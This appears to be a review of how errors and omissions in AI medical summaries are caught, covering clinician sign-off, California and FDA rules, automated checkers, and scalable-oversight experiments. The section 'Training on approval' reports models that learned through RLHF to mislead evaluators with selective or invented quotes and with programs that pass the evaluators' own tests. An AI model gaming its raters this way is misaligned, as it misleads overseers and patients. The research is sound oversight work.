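More time doesn't guarantee a complete check either, especially for omissions. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, asked three clinicians to highlight important content in source documents that was missing from AI summaries. In the 38 reviews without software assistance, they took an average of 11.4 minutes and found only about half of the omissions.

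The clinicians may have skipped some of the other half because they considered those sentences unimportant. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had labelled which sentences counted as omissions, partly by reference to a summary that a person had written. When two clinicians labelled a sample of documents of the same kinds, their labels did not fully match GPT-5's or each other's. Still, the reviewing clinicians had the full source, clear instructions to look for omissions and far more time than the physicians in Seoul. A doctor who reads a draft for half a minute at the end of a visit will probably find fewer omissions.

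Hospitals could do the slow check on only a sample of summaries. At the pace of Kambhamettu and colleagues' physicians, checking 100 signed summaries would take 17 to 42 hours and cost $1,000 to $2,500 at their rate of pay. The hospital would learn how many errors of each kind its ordinary sign-off misses. This would not protect patients whose summaries were outside the sample, but it could show, for example, that the software should stop expanding abbreviations on its own.

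### California's exemption for reviewed messages

California accepts clinician review as a substitute for telling patients that AI generated a message. Under AB 3030, a state law in force since January 2025, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health must include a notice that AI generated the message and instructions for reaching a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message.

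The law sets no standard for the review. It does not require the provider to compare the message with the record, look for omissions or spend a minimum amount of time. A 32-second edit would presumably satisfy the law, as would the reviews in which the Baltimore and Washington doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

There are good arguments for the exemption. It gives hospitals a reason to have someone read the messages, and a provider who approves a message takes some responsibility for it. A notice on every message might do little good, like other general warnings about AI. And if reviewed AI drafts are more complete and correct than doctors' own notes, as the ratings in Seoul suggest, it would be odd to put a warning only on the drafts.

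The exemption also has a drawback for patients. Without the notice, a patient who receives an AI-drafted message under her doctor's name will assume that the doctor wrote it. In experiments by Reis and colleagues, that belief alone raised people's trust. The patient may therefore check a reviewed message less carefully, even though any errors left in it are ones the doctor missed.

Review removes errors, particularly fabrications, so a reviewed message is usually safer than the same message unreviewed. But in the paediatric trial, 20 of 44 errors remained after review, so the evidence supports a weaker assumption than the one behind the exemption. A notice saying that AI drafted the message and a named clinician reviewed it would be accurate and take one sentence, though nobody seems to have tested whether it would help patients find more errors.

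The law applies to health care providers, so it does not cover a consumer product such as Health in ChatGPT, where no clinician reviews the answers.

### The federal exemption for decision-support software

US device law relies on clinicians in a different way. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as one. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* set out the conditions. To qualify, software must meet all four:

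1. It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as those from a scanner or a laboratory instrument.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them.

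The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, but that the revision keeps many existing policies. According to McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*, the most notable change was a more relaxed reading of the third condition.

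The exemption does not cover software that makes recommendations to patients. The FDA (2026) states in the guidance that its existing digital health policies still apply to software that meets the definition of a device, including software for patients or caregivers. Some AI summaries may still reach patients without FDA review, because a product is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, and a tool that only explains a record in plain language may not meet that definition.

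It makes sense to treat patients differently, because the fourth condition works only if the reader has the knowledge to judge the basis of a recommendation, and most patients don't. But the same text can reach a patient through a doctor. Software might draft a follow-up plan for a clinician, who can review its basis and who signs it before the patient reads it. The patient's protection then depends on whether the clinician actually reviewed that basis.

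The fourth condition concerns whether the software is designed and intended to let a professional review the basis for its statements. The clinicians in these studies could do this and still missed many errors. Seeing the basis for each statement also does little to reveal omissions, for the same reason that provenance links do little.

This evidence is only indirectly relevant to the federal rule because the doctors were editing notes and messages, not deciding whether to follow a recommendation. A doctor may think harder about a proposed drug than about the wording of a discharge summary. But the studies do show that regulators can't assume doctors will find the errors just because they have the chance to review the text.

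### Who answers for a missed error

Clinicians who sign off on a document put their names on it, and doctors' organizations are resisting the responsibility that comes with doing so. In a discussion paper of 18 August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers responded that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of such devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

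The providers have an obvious interest in this answer, but the studies give it some support. A doctor sees one draft at a time and may never learn that the model regularly gets a particular abbreviation wrong. A developer with access to thousands of drafts and signed versions could find the pattern and fix it for everyone. But if a draft mentions a referral the doctor never made, only someone who was at the visit can know that, however much testing the developer does. It would be reasonable to hold developers responsible for errors that recur across many patients, and to hold clinicians responsible for errors they could have recognized from the visit.

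Responsibility for omissions is hard to assign under either approach. The developer can argue that the doctor should have added the missing finding, and the doctor can argue that the draft gave no sign anything was missing.

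## Automated checks for missing and unsupported content

An *automated checker* is software, usually a language model, that compares a summary with its source record and flags errors. It can check hundreds of sentences in under half a minute for a few cents. Most checkers look for fabrications and distortions, and in tests the better ones perform nearly as well as an individual clinician. Checkers for omissions are newer and harder to build because they must estimate how important each piece of information is. Researchers have mostly based these estimates on what doctors write for other doctors.

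### Checking each statement for support

VeriFact, which Chung and colleagues built at Stanford, works in three steps:

1. It splits the summary into sentences or into single claims, such as "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock."
2. For each claim, it searches the patient's notes for the most relevant facts, up to 50 of them.
3. A language model compares the claim with those facts and labels it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed", with a reason.

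In this example, the nurses had written that the patient was intubated for a procedure, so VeriFact labelled the claim "Not Supported". That label roughly corresponds to a distortion, and "Not Addressed" to a fabrication. VeriFact often confused the two labels, but a patient has reason to doubt a statement that receives either one.

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on two accounts of each of 100 patients' hospital stays, one written by a doctor and one by an AI. Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements, which took 1,618 hours in total, or about two and a half minutes per label. On the AI-written accounts, VeriFact matched the clinicians' majority label for 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of sentences. Individual clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences. The researchers suggest that VeriFact is better at this labelling than the average clinician.

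The comparison favors VeriFact, because a majority vote removes many individual slips, while two clinicians compared with each other can both slip. Suppose each clinician is wrong about a claim with probability $e$, independently of the others, and that there are only two possible labels. Two clinicians then agree with probability

$$(1 - e)^2 + e^2$$

For this to equal 88.5%, $e$ must be about 6%. A typical clinician would then judge about 94% of single claims correctly, better than VeriFact's 88.8%. For sentences, the same calculation gives 92%, about level with VeriFact. That is still a good result for Llama 3.1, a freely available model from 2024.

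The clinicians agreed mostly on claims that were plainly supported. Where at least one clinician had labelled an AI-written claim "Not Supported", their average agreement was only 34%. That is close to the 33% produced by a two-to-one split, in which one of the three possible pairs agrees. The three clinicians therefore usually disagreed about a claim if one of them thought it was unsupported, which makes a checker's answers on doubtful claims hard to grade.

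VeriFact's accuracy also depends on its search. When it retrieved only five facts per claim, its agreement with clinicians on whether individual claims were supported fell from 89% to 72%, presumably because it often failed to find the supporting passage. The software can also make mistakes when splitting text into claims. From one sentence listing several tests and findings, it extracted the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes. *FactEHR*, a collection of 2,168 clinical notes split into facts, shows that language models differ widely at this step, with Llama 3 producing fewer and less consistent facts than Gemini. If the software drops a claim while splitting the summary, no later step checks that claim.

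An automated checker may also flag correct details that a doctor adds to an AI draft from memory. On accounts written by doctors, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians only about 79% of the time, even when it just had to classify statements as supported or not. Those doctors had known things that were not in the available notes. A hospital that uses both a checker and doctor review might do better to run the checker before the doctor edits.

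### How many flags are false alarms

In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) had models grade whole texts instead of single claims. Twelve physicians rated the risk in 840 AI-written texts from 1 (none) to 4 (high). Of these texts, 190 were plain-language versions of radiologists' conclusions, similar to what patients read. To get enough errors, the researchers told the model that wrote the texts to include either no mistakes or mistakes of a randomly chosen severity.

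Without special training, GPT-4o flagged 83.5% of the texts that physicians considered unsafe (level 3 or 4) and passed 86.1% of the safe ones. The MedVAL training method uses artificial errors to teach a model to grade texts. It helped small models a great deal. After this training, GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms but also caught fewer of the unsafe texts (79.2%).

An automated checker can detect that a summary contains an error but identify the wrong statement as the error. In one example, a radiologist had found nothing on a chest X-ray to suggest pneumonia. The AI summary correctly said that there was no air space opacity, then added "Suggestive of pneumonia." A physician rated this high risk. A model without the MedVAL training rated it low risk and reported the correct statement about opacity as the error.

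The share of flags that are false alarms depends on how common unsafe texts are. If a fraction $\pi$ of texts are unsafe, the probability that a flagged text really is unsafe is

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.835\,\pi}{0.835\,\pi + 0.139\,(1 - \pi)}$$

using GPT-4o's rates before training. In the test, about 56% of the texts were unsafe, so 88% of flags would be right. If only 10% of a hospital's summaries were unsafe, 40% of flags would be right, and at 2% only 11% would be. A better summarizer therefore makes the same checker's flags less believable, and a patient who has seen several false alarms may stop reading them.

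Fabricated claims made up 45.7% of the errors in the test and missing claims 14.0%, whereas doctors who review real record summaries mostly report more omissions than fabrications.

### Learning from what doctors included

A checker that starts from the statements in a summary, as VeriFact does, cannot catch the missing lung nodule in the invented example. OmitEHR, by Lin and colleagues at Stanford, starts from the record. It learns from thousands of past cases which sentences doctors chose to include in their own summaries, then looks in the record for similar sentences that the AI summary lacks.

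GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, first labeled each sentence in the notes from 5,000 past hospital stays by whether the doctor's account of the stay included its content. The labeling cost $678.

To test the labels, two clinicians independently labelled 300 of the sentences. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. (Their version gives partial credit for near misses.) The clinicians' kappa with each other was 0.647. GPT-5-mini's was 0.454 with one clinician and 0.414 with the other, so its labels were noticeably less reliable than a clinician's. But many of the disputed sentences were borderline. In 58 cases both clinicians disagreed with GPT-5-mini, and a third reviewer,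 who could not see whose label was whose, sided with GPT-5-mini in 26 of them.

In the second step, the researchers trained a much smaller language model to predict the labels. It estimates the probability that a doctor would include a sentence's content, based on the sentence's wording and position, the type of note, how often the notes repeat it, and the sentences around it. In 750 stays kept aside for testing, it ranked an included sentence above an absent one 83% of the time. GPT-5-mini, asked directly which sentences a physician would include, did so 81% of the time. But GPT-5-mini had also made the labels the small model learned from. Measured against the clinicians' own labels on the 300 sentences, the small model scored 82% and GPT-5-mini 86%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

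In the third step, OmitEHR takes the 100 most salient sentences of a new record, uses a language model to check whether the AI summary covers each one, and treats those it does not cover as candidate omissions. In the final test, on 25 hospital stays, this left an average of 25 candidates per summary. The limit of 100 reduces the number of sentences the model has to check, but on average the top 100 contained only 52% of the sentences that the labels marked as included, and OmitEHR cannot flag the other 48%. Hospital notes repeat information, so the share of important facts it misses this way is probably smaller.

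### What two clinicians made of the flags

For the final test, Gemini 2.5 Pro summarized each of the 25 stays. Two clinicians then reviewed OmitEHR's ten highest-ranked candidates for each summary, along with ten from a pipeline that used GPT-5-mini to judge salience. They did not know which system had produced which list.

| Average per summary, out of ten candidates | OmitEHR | Full language-model pipeline |
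|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Rejected by both clinicians | 4.36 | 6.68 |

OmitEHR found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed in 24 of the 25 summaries, compared with 12 for the other pipeline. Its advantage came from the lower-ranked candidates, since the two systems did about equally well on the top-ranked one.

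I would give more weight to the stricter count of 2.84 omissions per summary. The clinicians agreed only moderately about OmitEHR's candidates (a kappa of 0.43), and the test included no decoys (unimportant or already covered sentences) to show how readily they would confirm any candidate. Each candidate also came with an AI-written explanation of what it added to the summary, which may have swayed them. Because OmitEHR removes only identical sentences, two differently worded sentences about the same fact could count as two omissions. Even so, nearly three agreed omissions per summary is a lot for a strong 2025 model, and OmitEHR may have missed others, which someone could count only by reading all the notes.

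When the clinicians rejected a candidate, it was usually because it was clinically unimportant, not because the summary already covered it. The system is weaker at judging what is important than at checking what the summary covers.

The version in this test took 19.5 seconds and cost $0.13 per summary. With GPT-5-mini checking the coverage, the cost falls to $0.03. Physician validation in the experiment on provenance links cost $10 to $25 per summary, though it was more complete and the notes were much shorter.

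### Other ways to estimate importance

CARE, the system by Bedi and colleagues, uses a language model to score each sentence of the record for importance and for how well the summary covers it. It then uses labelled documents to set the cutoff for flagging a sentence as a possible omission, so that on average no more than a chosen share of omissions goes unflagged. The researchers set that share at 15%. To meet this target for hospital stays, CARE had to flag 62% to 66% of the sentences in the notes. Because the limit applies to an average over documents, CARE still left at least one omission unflagged in 56% to 94% of long documents, so a patient can't infer from the 15% limit that her own summary is nearly complete.

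When clinicians used CARE, they or the software found 79% of the omissions, and the reviews took no longer than without it. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose from 50% to 60%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Flagging an omission helps a patient only if someone acts on it, and when software rechecked the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without CARE.

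According to Lin and colleagues, MED-OMIT extracts facts from a conversation between doctor and patient, finds those missing from the AI's note and rates the importance of each by how much it changes a simulated list of possible diagnoses. *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023) reports that these ratings are in line with medical experts' judgement. This is a sensible test for a note that another doctor will use to make a diagnosis. But a patient also needs information that does not affect the diagnosis, such as the date of her next appointment.

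### Important to a doctor, important to a patient

OmitEHR has a similar limitation. Suppose a woman spends two nights in hospital after fainting, and her notes include these two sentences:

> Telemetry x 48h, no arrhythmia.

> Told pt no driving until cardiology clinic.

Suppose an AI summary of a patient's hospital stay omits two sentences from her record, one reporting two days of normal heart monitoring and the other telling her not to drive. A doctor writing an account of the stay would almost always include the monitoring result because it is the main result, but would probably leave out the driving advice because it belongs with the discharge instructions in another part of the document. Say that OmitEHR gives the monitoring sentence a salience of 0.90 and the driving sentence 0.15, and that the hundredth-ranked sentence in her record scores 0.60. OmitEHR checks only the top hundred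 sentences, so it flags the missing monitoring result but never checks the driving advice. Her cardiologist can manage without that advice, but if the patient reads only the AI summary and has forgotten what she was told, she may drive home and faint at the wheel.

OmitEHR learned from doctors' accounts of hospital stays, which leave out much of what patients act on. In their instructions for the competing pipeline, Lin and colleagues tell GPT-5-mini that these accounts do not include separate medication lists or follow-up appointments. Doctors can reasonably omit this information because it appears elsewhere in the discharge summary, but a patient who asks a chatbot to summarize her stay expects to find it all in one place.

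If doctors often forget to mention incidental findings such as the nodule, the model learns from their accounts that incidental findings have low salience. The checker would then be least likely to flag the kinds of omissions that doctors habitually make. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the accounts may not contain everything of clinical importance.

Retraining might fix part of this. Lin and colleagues say their method should work for any kind of summary for which clinician-written examples exist, and discharge instructions written for patients would be an obvious choice. The questions patients send after a visit could also show what they needed to know. CARE would be easier to adapt because its importance scores come from written instructions, which could state that the reader is a patient. Its limit on missed omissions would still require new labelled documents. The study's settings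 require at least 19, though a larger set reduces the number of flags.

Clinicians and patients would both have to help choose those labels. Clinicians would supply findings that patients have never heard of, such as the nodule, and patients would supply things that doctors take for granted.

### Errors in the checker

A checker's scores can also be misleading. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, studied summaries that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote for clinicians from data that patients had entered in an app, such as symptoms, medications and mood. A second model, from Mistral, scored 103 summaries from 0 to 1. Completeness averaged 0.86 and varied more than any other quality, with at least one summary scoring 0. When the researchers read the low-scoring summaries, they found that the scores were low mainly because the patient's name did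 not appear after the first sentence, rather than because clinical information was missing.

The instructions for the summaries had asked for the name in every sentence, so the AI judge's criticism had some basis, but it was useless as a measure of completeness. The researchers discovered this only by reading the summaries. The judge also marked down one summary for dating an assessment 21 November instead of 21 November 2025, which hardly seems an error.

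Clinicians at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London also reviewed summaries from the app, which is made by Careology, the researchers' employer. The clinicians' criteria partly differed from the AI judge's, so the study can't show how often they agreed with it. They criticized summaries for medication errors, but the model had never received the medication information they expected. An automated checker with the same incomplete data would have found nothing missing.

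The model that checks a summary may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it, particularly if they are the same model. In the VeriFact preprint, Llama 3.1 wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims. For the published version, the researchers also tried judges from other model families, according to the accompanying dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026). In the OmitEHR test, Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the summaries and judged what they covered. If a model reads "BS normal" as normal breath sounds when the doctor meant bowel sounds, it may write the wrong sentence and then, when checking it, find that the note supports it.

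Bedi and colleagues simulated part of this problem by adding mistakes to the labels used to set CARE's threshold for fabrications. The added mistakes matched those of the model that scores the sentences. The threshold was meant to leave an unflagged fabrication in at most 15% of summaries, but with these mistakes the figure rose to 16–17% in two sets of documents and 27% in a third. CARE's labels come from GPT-5 and its scores from GPT-5-mini, and the researchers warn that related models may well share errors.

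Tests that use deliberate errors, like those for MedVAL, can miss this weakness. A model told to insert a mistake may have read the source correctly, so another copy of it could find the mistake. When a model really misreads the source, the copy is more likely to misread it the same way. Using a different company's model as the checker should help, though models trained on similar text may still share some misunderstandings. The safest test is to have clinicians look for errors in a sample of ordinary summaries that the checker has passed.

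### Flags for patients

No one appears to have tested any of these checkers with patients. VeriFact produces explanations for clinicians, OmitEHR is meant to flag omissions before a summary reaches the clinician, and CARE's three test readers were clinicians.

Patients shown the same flags would be unable to judge which omissions were real. Of ten OmitEHR candidates, about three would be omissions that both clinicians considered real, three that only one did and four that neither did, and the patient would have no way to tell them apart. The flags are also sentences from the notes, so a patient would still need "Incidental 7 mm RLL lung nodule" put into plain language.

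Lin and colleagues suggest returning the candidate omissions to the AI so it can revise the summary. The patient would get a more complete text with no flags to interpret, but it would be longer and might include things she didn't need. The software could instead turn the most important candidates into questions for the next appointment, such as "My notes mention a spot on my lung and another scan in six months. Has anyone arranged it?" A false alarm would take a minute of the doctor's time and perhaps worry the patient a little, while a real omission would reach someone who can judge it. Researchers have given non-experts AI-written critiques to help them judge other kinds of AI output, but it is unknown whether patients would ask such questions.

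## Experiments in which non-experts judge AI output with AI help

AI safety researchers have tested several ways for AI to help people judge AI output that they could not judge well alone. In most of the early experiments, the help made people more accurate. In newer ones, people followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their average accuracy could improve while they caught fewer of its mistakes. None of the participants were patients reading their own records.

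### Summaries as an early test

Researchers studied summaries early on because checking a summary of a long text takes so much reading. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize whole books, mostly novels. The model summarized a book in short sections, then repeatedly summarized the summaries until only one was left. At each step, paid evaluators compared the new summary only with the text that went into it. After the first step, that text consisted of other summaries, so the evaluators could grade the model without reading the book. Reading whole books would have made each judgement more than 50 times as expensive.

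For the final test, evaluators did read the books, which were 40 popular titles from 2020. They gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, a score that some human-written summaries also received. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human-written ones and often left out important details.

This way of checking hides omissions. If each step keeps a share $r$ of the important details, then $k$ steps keep

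$$r^k$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $k = 3$, 73% of the details remain. An evaluator at the last step would find a tenth of the important details missing, because the text she was given already lacked the others. Software could summarize a long medical record in the same way, note by note. If the summary of the emergency visit left out the lung nodule in the invented example, nobody who checked only the later summaries could find the omission.

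Judging a passage in isolation can also lead to misreading it. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model was given too little of the chapter to make this clear, and it wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked evaluators to look for flaws in short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some evaluators also saw up to eight AI-written criticisms. One criticism in the dataset was that a summary should have mentioned that the story took place in a video game.

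To test whether the criticisms led people to real flaws, the researchers asked some of the evaluators to write summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw. Other evaluators found the planted flaw 27% of the time without the AI's criticisms and 45% of the time with them. The criticisms also led evaluators to find fault with more of the ordinary AI summaries, 78% instead of 54%.

Most of the AI's criticisms were about missing content, which is also where its help added the most. That is encouraging for patients, because citations and provenance links cannot point to something a summary leaves out. However, many of the additional criticisms were minor. Evaluators with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws, even though they had as much time as they wanted and a text of at most about 3,000 words that required no specialist knowledge.

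The AI also sometimes detected that a summary was poor without being able to name the problem. Saunders and colleagues tried choosing the better of two summaries using either the model's own score for whether a summary was flawed or people's ratings of how serious the model's written criticisms were. The model's score worked better. A patient who asks for criticisms and gets none therefore shouldn't conclude that the summary is complete.

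### Non-experts, experts and an unreliable assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) builds on researcher Ajeya Cotra's idea of "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task on which an AI is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable results from the AI without expert help, and the experts grade the results at the end.

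Bowman and colleagues give an example close to the patient's situation, in which a group of non-clinicians tries to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. They did not test this case. Their participants answered exam questions, many of which required specialist knowledge, and questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which they had five minutes to answer. Participants could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes.

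| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone (best result) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone. They asked it for quotes from the story and looked them up, asked about each possible answer separately, and restarted the conversation to see whether the AI would contradict itself. A patient could do the same with a chatbot and her own medical record.

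The result comes from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one from each group for doing unusually well alone. The participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which of their methods worked. Even so, when the researchers combined the four participants' answers to the exam questions, the combined answer had the highest possible confidence for 84 of the 100 questions, and about 19% of those 84 were wrong.

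### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with judges who could not read the science-fiction stories they were asked about. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo read the story and each argued for one answer over three rounds. A program marked every quotation that matched the story word for word, and the researchers told the judges to trust only those.

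Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half of the time, they were right 78% of the time. Judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters.

Debate could help with omissions because one side has a reason to look for them. Suppose two AIs debated whether a summary leaves out anything that needs follow-up. In the invented example, the AI arguing that something is missing could quote "Incidental 7 mm RLL lung nodule, radiology rec CT chest 6 mo", and a program could confirm that these words are in the note. The patient would then know about the nodule whichever AI won the debate.

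She would still have to decide whether it mattered, and the other AI could reply that most such nodules are harmless. The questions in the experiment were easier in this respect, because everyone who had read the stories without a time limit agreed on the answers, whereas clinicians often disagree about which omissions are important. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the AI arguing for the right answer had argued weakly, often with poorly chosen quotes. In a patient's debate, that AI could likewise quote a trivial omission and overlook the nodule.

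Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive, for example by having them write several arguments and using the one that a second model rated most convincing. This made AI judges more accurate when two AIs debated but less accurate when a single AI advised them, because the added persuasiveness then mostly helped the wrong answers. The researchers did not repeat this comparison with human judges, but the result is a warning for patients, who usually hear from only one AI.

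### Training on approval

Training on people's ratings can also make a model more persuasive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to write answers with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes the answers better or only more convincing.

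They trained small models to answer questions about stories and to write computer programs. For the story questions, they used judgements from Khan and colleagues' experiment and general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, after observing that people checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. New evaluators then judged the models' work from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

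The training made the models' work barely more correct, but evaluators approved of it more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points. They also accepted far more of the wrong answers:

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

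Nobody told the models to mislead, but after training they defended wrong answers about the stories with more consistent arguments and with convincing quotes that were selective or invented. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent about as much time on each answer as before, so carelessness does not explain the change.

These were small models from 2023 and the evaluators were in a hurry, so the percentages may not apply to today's chatbots. But Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct. Those models did become more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests the problem comes from errors that human raters miss.

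Patients' ratings would miss most omissions. Suppose a developer asks patients to rate their summaries and trains its model on the scores. Leaving out a finding then changes the average rating by

$$\Delta = c - qa$$

where $c$ is what the summary gains by being shorter and less worrying, $q$ is the share of patients who notice the omission, and $a$ is how many points they take off for it. Training favors the omission whenever $q$ is below $c/a$. If leaving out a nodule adds 0.1 points on average and patients who notice take off 3, the model learns to mention it only if more than one patient in 30 notices. Those numbers are made up, but hardly any patients would notice that a summary left out a nodule they had never heard of.

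For a medication the patient stopped taking, $q$ is high, so training on her ratings would make the model more accurate about her medications. Training on patients' approval would tend to remove the errors that patients can catch and could make the others more common. No one appears to have tested this prediction with record summaries, but it fits the finding by Tan and colleagues that users' ratings of conversations about upcoming doctor's visits were not significantly correlated with clinicians' ratings.

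Patients' ratings are still the best evidence of whether a summary makes sense to them. A developer could use these ratings to measure only clarity and have clinicians check completeness against the record. It could also ask patients to rate the summary again after their next appointment, when a doctor may have told some of them what it left out.

### Evidence or the AI's answer

More recent experiments have compared different kinds of help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), people checked single sentences from answers that Google's AI, Gemini, gave to users' questions. A second AI researched each sentence on the web, collected quotes, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Separate groups of about 70 people saw different parts of the second AI's work.

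The researchers concentrated on 280 sentences about which the second AI was unsure. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time.

- People who saw only the search results and quotes were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did about as well as people without help (64.0% against 61.5%).
- People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were right about 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

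Only the first kind of help significantly improved overall accuracy. Showing people two opposing sets of reasoning and verdicts, a short form of debate, neither helped nor harmed them. As people gained experience, accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% across all sentences. In that later round, the quotes no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and seeing everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made people less accurate.

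For patients, this supports showing passages from the record instead of an AI's assurance that the summary is correct. Irons and colleagues had a similar result with articles about endangered animals. But DeepMind's participants checked one sentence at a time, because reliable answers were easier to obtain for sentences than for whole responses. The experiment therefore could not measure whether they noticed omissions.

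In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people answered difficult questions, some of them after seeing the two answers that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated most likely. Seeing these answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

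The researchers also had the AI split questions into smaller ones and pass those it was unsure about to people. This helped with questions about a long text, but not when people had to decide whether an AI was being deceptive. In some cases, the AI's smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and didn't address whether anyone was behaving suspiciously. An AI that splits up the task of checking a medical summary could similarly produce questions about every statement in the summary without including one about what was left out.

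*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and least encouraging of these experiments. In it, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI's plan was safe or its answer biased. Three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted. In one condition, participants saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, in random order and with a reason for each.

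The list barely changed overall accuracy, which went from 62.5% to 61.7%. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on questions that Sonnet got right on its own, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions it got wrong. Splitting questions into smaller ones, using Gemini, had a similar effect. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but on questions Gemini got wrong it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The AI had usually answered the smaller questions already. In 86.5% of cases from one set of questions about different cultures, it left people nothing to answer.

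As with the students who saw highlighted answers, overall accuracy can rise despite this loss if the AI is usually right. If Sonnet had been right 95% of the time and the effects had stayed the same, the list would have raised overall accuracy by about six points, even though people would still have corrected 44% fewer of Sonnet's mistakes.

Shi and colleagues caution that the AI's help may not explain all the differences between conditions. For example, on some questions the AI that helped people could not search the web, while the AI used for comparison could, so part of the drop may come from worse advice. The three recent studies are also not independent, because Rishub Jain was a lead researcher on all of them. But their results agree with Bowman and colleagues' observation that people sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible.

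### Whether these methods would work for patients

AI companies do not seem to rely on these methods yet. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such a scalable oversight method in production. The argument that they could nevertheless help patients check summaries of their records depends on four premises:

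1. The patient can judge small parts of the problem, even if she can't judge the whole.
2. The AI helper reports what the summary leaves out.
3. The patient makes the effort to use the help.
4. Someone can later discover whether her verdict was wrong.

Patients can judge some of the small parts, such as whether two doses match, but they usually can't judge whether a finding like the nodule matters. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that most oversight methods assume a person can judge every part correctly, although experts may disagree about some of them. Splitting the task is still useful as long as each part is easier than the whole.

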